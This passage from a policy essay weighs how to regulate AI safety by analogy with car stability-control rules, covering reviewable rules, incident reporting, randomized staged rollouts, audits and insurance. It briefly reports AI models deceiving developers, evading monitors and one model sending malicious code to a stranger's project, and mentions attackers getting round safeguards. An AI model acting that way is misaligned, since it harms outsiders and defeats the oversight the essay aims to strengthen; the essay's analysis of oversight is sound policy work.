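| Adopt the rule now and review it after three years | $1.5 billion | $8.4 billion | $9.9 billion |

The reviewable rule is better than the permanent one because lawmakers can drop it if it fails, and better than waiting because, on average, it does more good than harm while they find out whether it works. The table is based on an assumption that favors waiting, namely that lawmakers will learn whether the rule works even if no company has to do anything. If the evidence comes only from applying the rule, lawmakers gain nothing by waiting for it.

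Several changes to the example can reverse this result. If the rule had only a 10 percent chance of working, it would on average lose $1.5 billion in the first three years and gain $2.8 billion in the next seven. The trial would still be better than never finding out whether the rule works, but worse than waiting if the evidence would arrive anyway.

Start-up costs also favour waiting. Suppose companies must spend $3 billion up front and can't recover it. Under a reviewable rule they always spend that money, but if the lawmaker waits, they spend it only if the rule works. The totals are then $6.9 billion for the reviewable rule and $7.5 billion for waiting.

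The review also has to be able to end the rule. Sceptics worry that bad standards will persist. Officials may defend a programme they run, and firms that sell compliance services will want to keep their customers. If a useless rule has an even chance of surviving its review, the reviewable rule is worth about $7.5 billion, compared with $8.4 billion for waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of survival exceeds about 31 percent.

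An automatic expiry date would make a useless rule easier to end, but it could also end a good one if Congress failed to vote in time. In this example, losing a rule that works costs $4 billion a year, while keeping a useless one costs $1 billion. If the review is inconclusive and the odds that the rule works are still 30 percent, lawmakers should keep it. They could specify in the law which results would end the rule, which would leave less room for argument later.

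If the rule produces no evidence, lawmakers know no more after three years than they did at the start, so a rule with a review date is worth the same $5 billion as a permanent one.

### Where the comparison with cars is weakest

#### Attackers who adapt

A filter can become less effective even if no one changes it, because attackers keep looking for new ways around it. A measurement from last year may no longer be accurate.

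Regulators could respond by repeating the test every few months, attacking each company's safeguards and requiring it to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline. The AI Security Institute's timed attacks showed that testers can rank safeguards even if all of them eventually fail. But a ranking does not show how many attacks a filter prevents, so its benefits remain much harder to estimate than those of stability control.

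#### Models that change within months

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Companies change the model and the software around it, and people use it in new ways. Rulemaking is slower. Even the stability-control rule, which NHTSA finished unusually fast, took almost seven months.

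Duties that apply to a company stay relevant longer than those tied to a particular model. A requirement to report incidents, give testers access or maintain a way to shut a system down still makes sense after the company releases its next model.

Fast turnover also makes a rule easier to try out. A new safety device can take decades to reach every car on the road, but an AI company can add a safeguard for everyone who uses its hosted models within days, and remove it just as quickly if it fails. Where the safeguard is only software, start-up costs should be lower than for a car factory, so it should be cheaper to try a rule and drop it.

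#### Catastrophes too rare to count

In the worked example, the harm of $10 billion a year could come from many small losses or from a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average is the same, but reviewers would learn far less in the catastrophe case. If the rule does nothing, there is a 97.0 percent chance that three years will pass without a catastrophe. If the rule halves the risk, the chance is 98.5 percent. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore raise the probability that the rule works from 30 percent to only 30.3 percent.

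The 1 percent risk is also an assumption. With $1 trillion at stake, the rule is worth its $1 billion cost only if the yearly risk is above about 0.67 percent. Two lawmakers who agree on everything else can still vote differently if one thinks the risk is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 0.1 percent.

A regulator can study more common events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as a model evading its monitor or an attacker getting detailed answers about a weapon. A fall in these events is a reason to expect fewer catastrophes, just as fewer skids in the Iowa simulator were a reason to expect fewer crashes. However, the reduction on real roads was much smaller than in the simulator, and there may never be enough real catastrophes to correct an estimate of AI risk in the same way.

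Requiring a safeguard before the evidence is complete resembles buying insurance against a risk that nobody can estimate. The case for a rule is strongest if it costs little or also reduces common harms. The case for an expensive rule aimed only at catastrophes depends much more on how likely those catastrophes are judged to be.

### Building the missing record

#### Incident reports

From 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents each year. The state's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. When Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a stranger's project in July, nobody was hurt and the deception was aimed at outsiders, so a similar case would probably not count. The record needs to include near misses too, because otherwise it would have too few entries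 to be useful for statistics.

Bommasani and colleagues also say that existing regulators could act on some reports of harm without new powers over AI, and that the rest would show gaps in the law.

Regulators cannot calculate a rate of misconduct from reports unless they also know how much people use the models. Kahane solved a similar problem by using control crashes in place of mileage. An AI regulator could estimate use from reports of failures that a safeguard should not affect, such as ordinary software faults. Suppose reports of misconduct rise from 100 to 150 while reports of these control failures rise from 200 to 400. Use appears to have doubled, so the estimated rate of misconduct has fallen by 25 percent.

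That calculation fails if a company starts looking harder for misconduct but not for ordinary faults. The company would report more misconduct and look more dangerous than a competitor that didn't search. A regulator could prevent some of this distortion by requiring every company to check a random sample of tasks in the same way, and by penalizing companies for hiding incidents but not for finding them.

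#### Duties introduced in stages

Gradual adoption let NHTSA compare similar cars with and without stability control. Lawmakers could deliberately create such a comparison by applying a new requirement to part of the market first. State laws are unlikely to create one by accident, because companies often offer the same model nationwide.

Dividing the market by company would not work well either. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If a regulator chose two of the five at random to go first, there would be ten possible pairs. Even if the rule did nothing, there would be a one in ten chance that those two would then have the lowest rates of misconduct.

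A better test would randomly divide tasks within each company and apply the new safeguard to only one group. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, and the safeguard halves that rate. With about 47,000 tasks in each group, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A large developer could collect that many tasks quickly.

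In the worked example, applying the rule to only half of all use for three years gives up $0.75 billion in expected benefits. If the comparison shows whether the rule works, expected benefits over ten years total $9.15 billion, compared with $5 billion if lawmakers apply the rule to everyone and learn nothing.

People in the unprotected half bear the risk in the meantime, so this approach is best for common and fairly mild harms. It would be a bad way to test a weapons filter, because attackers would look for accounts without the filter and the attacks it is meant to stop are too rare to produce a measurable difference.

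#### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on access to private information. They propose four levels, and a promise to hire an auditor means little unless it specifies which one. The lowest level matches the best current practice. They recommend the second, which requires more access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do such an audit.

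To keep audits from going out of date, Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals and carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Software would monitor what changes daily.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an official body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because there are so few developers, the government could also do the testing itself, as under the SAFE AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch. Private auditing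 may be easier to expand if the number of developers grows.

An audit can establish that a safeguard exists and works as the company claims, but not that it prevents harm. NHTSA accepted engineering documents as proof that stability control corrected ploughing because crash data already showed that the systems reduced crashes. AI auditors would often be checking safeguards without such data, so they should also check how the company measures results.

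#### An IIHS for AI

Insurers fund IIHS because fewer crashes mean fewer claims. They would have the same reason to fund an AI tester only if they had to pay for harm caused by AI. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly and to buy only from frontier developers that have explicit insurance cover.

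Developers must also be legally responsible for the harm, or they have little reason to buy insurance. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would attach consequences to a company's other duties. It warns that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

An insurer-funded tester would probably concentrate on common losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would cover only a thousandth of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it has little financial reason to study how to prevent one. Governments would have to pay for most of that research.

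A tester could compare many AI products through ordinary accounts, much as IIHS can test cars that anyone can buy. It would need a company's permission, or a law requiring access, to examine models that the company uses only internally.

#### Rewards for going first

NHTSA gave carmakers credits for fitting stability control early, and they could use those credits to meet later targets. An AI regulator could give a company extra time to meet another requirement if the company introduced a safeguard early for a random group of users and published the results. The company should have to publish even if the safeguard failed, because otherwise the public record would contain mostly successes.

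Governments can also reward companies through their purchasing. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. This could begin before Congress passes a general law, though it would have little effect on developers that don't want government business.

Legal immunity would be a stronger incentive, but it would undermine the liability that gives insurers a reason to care about safety. Extra time to comply with a minor duty is a safer reward because it eventually runs out, and people harmed in the meantime can still sue.
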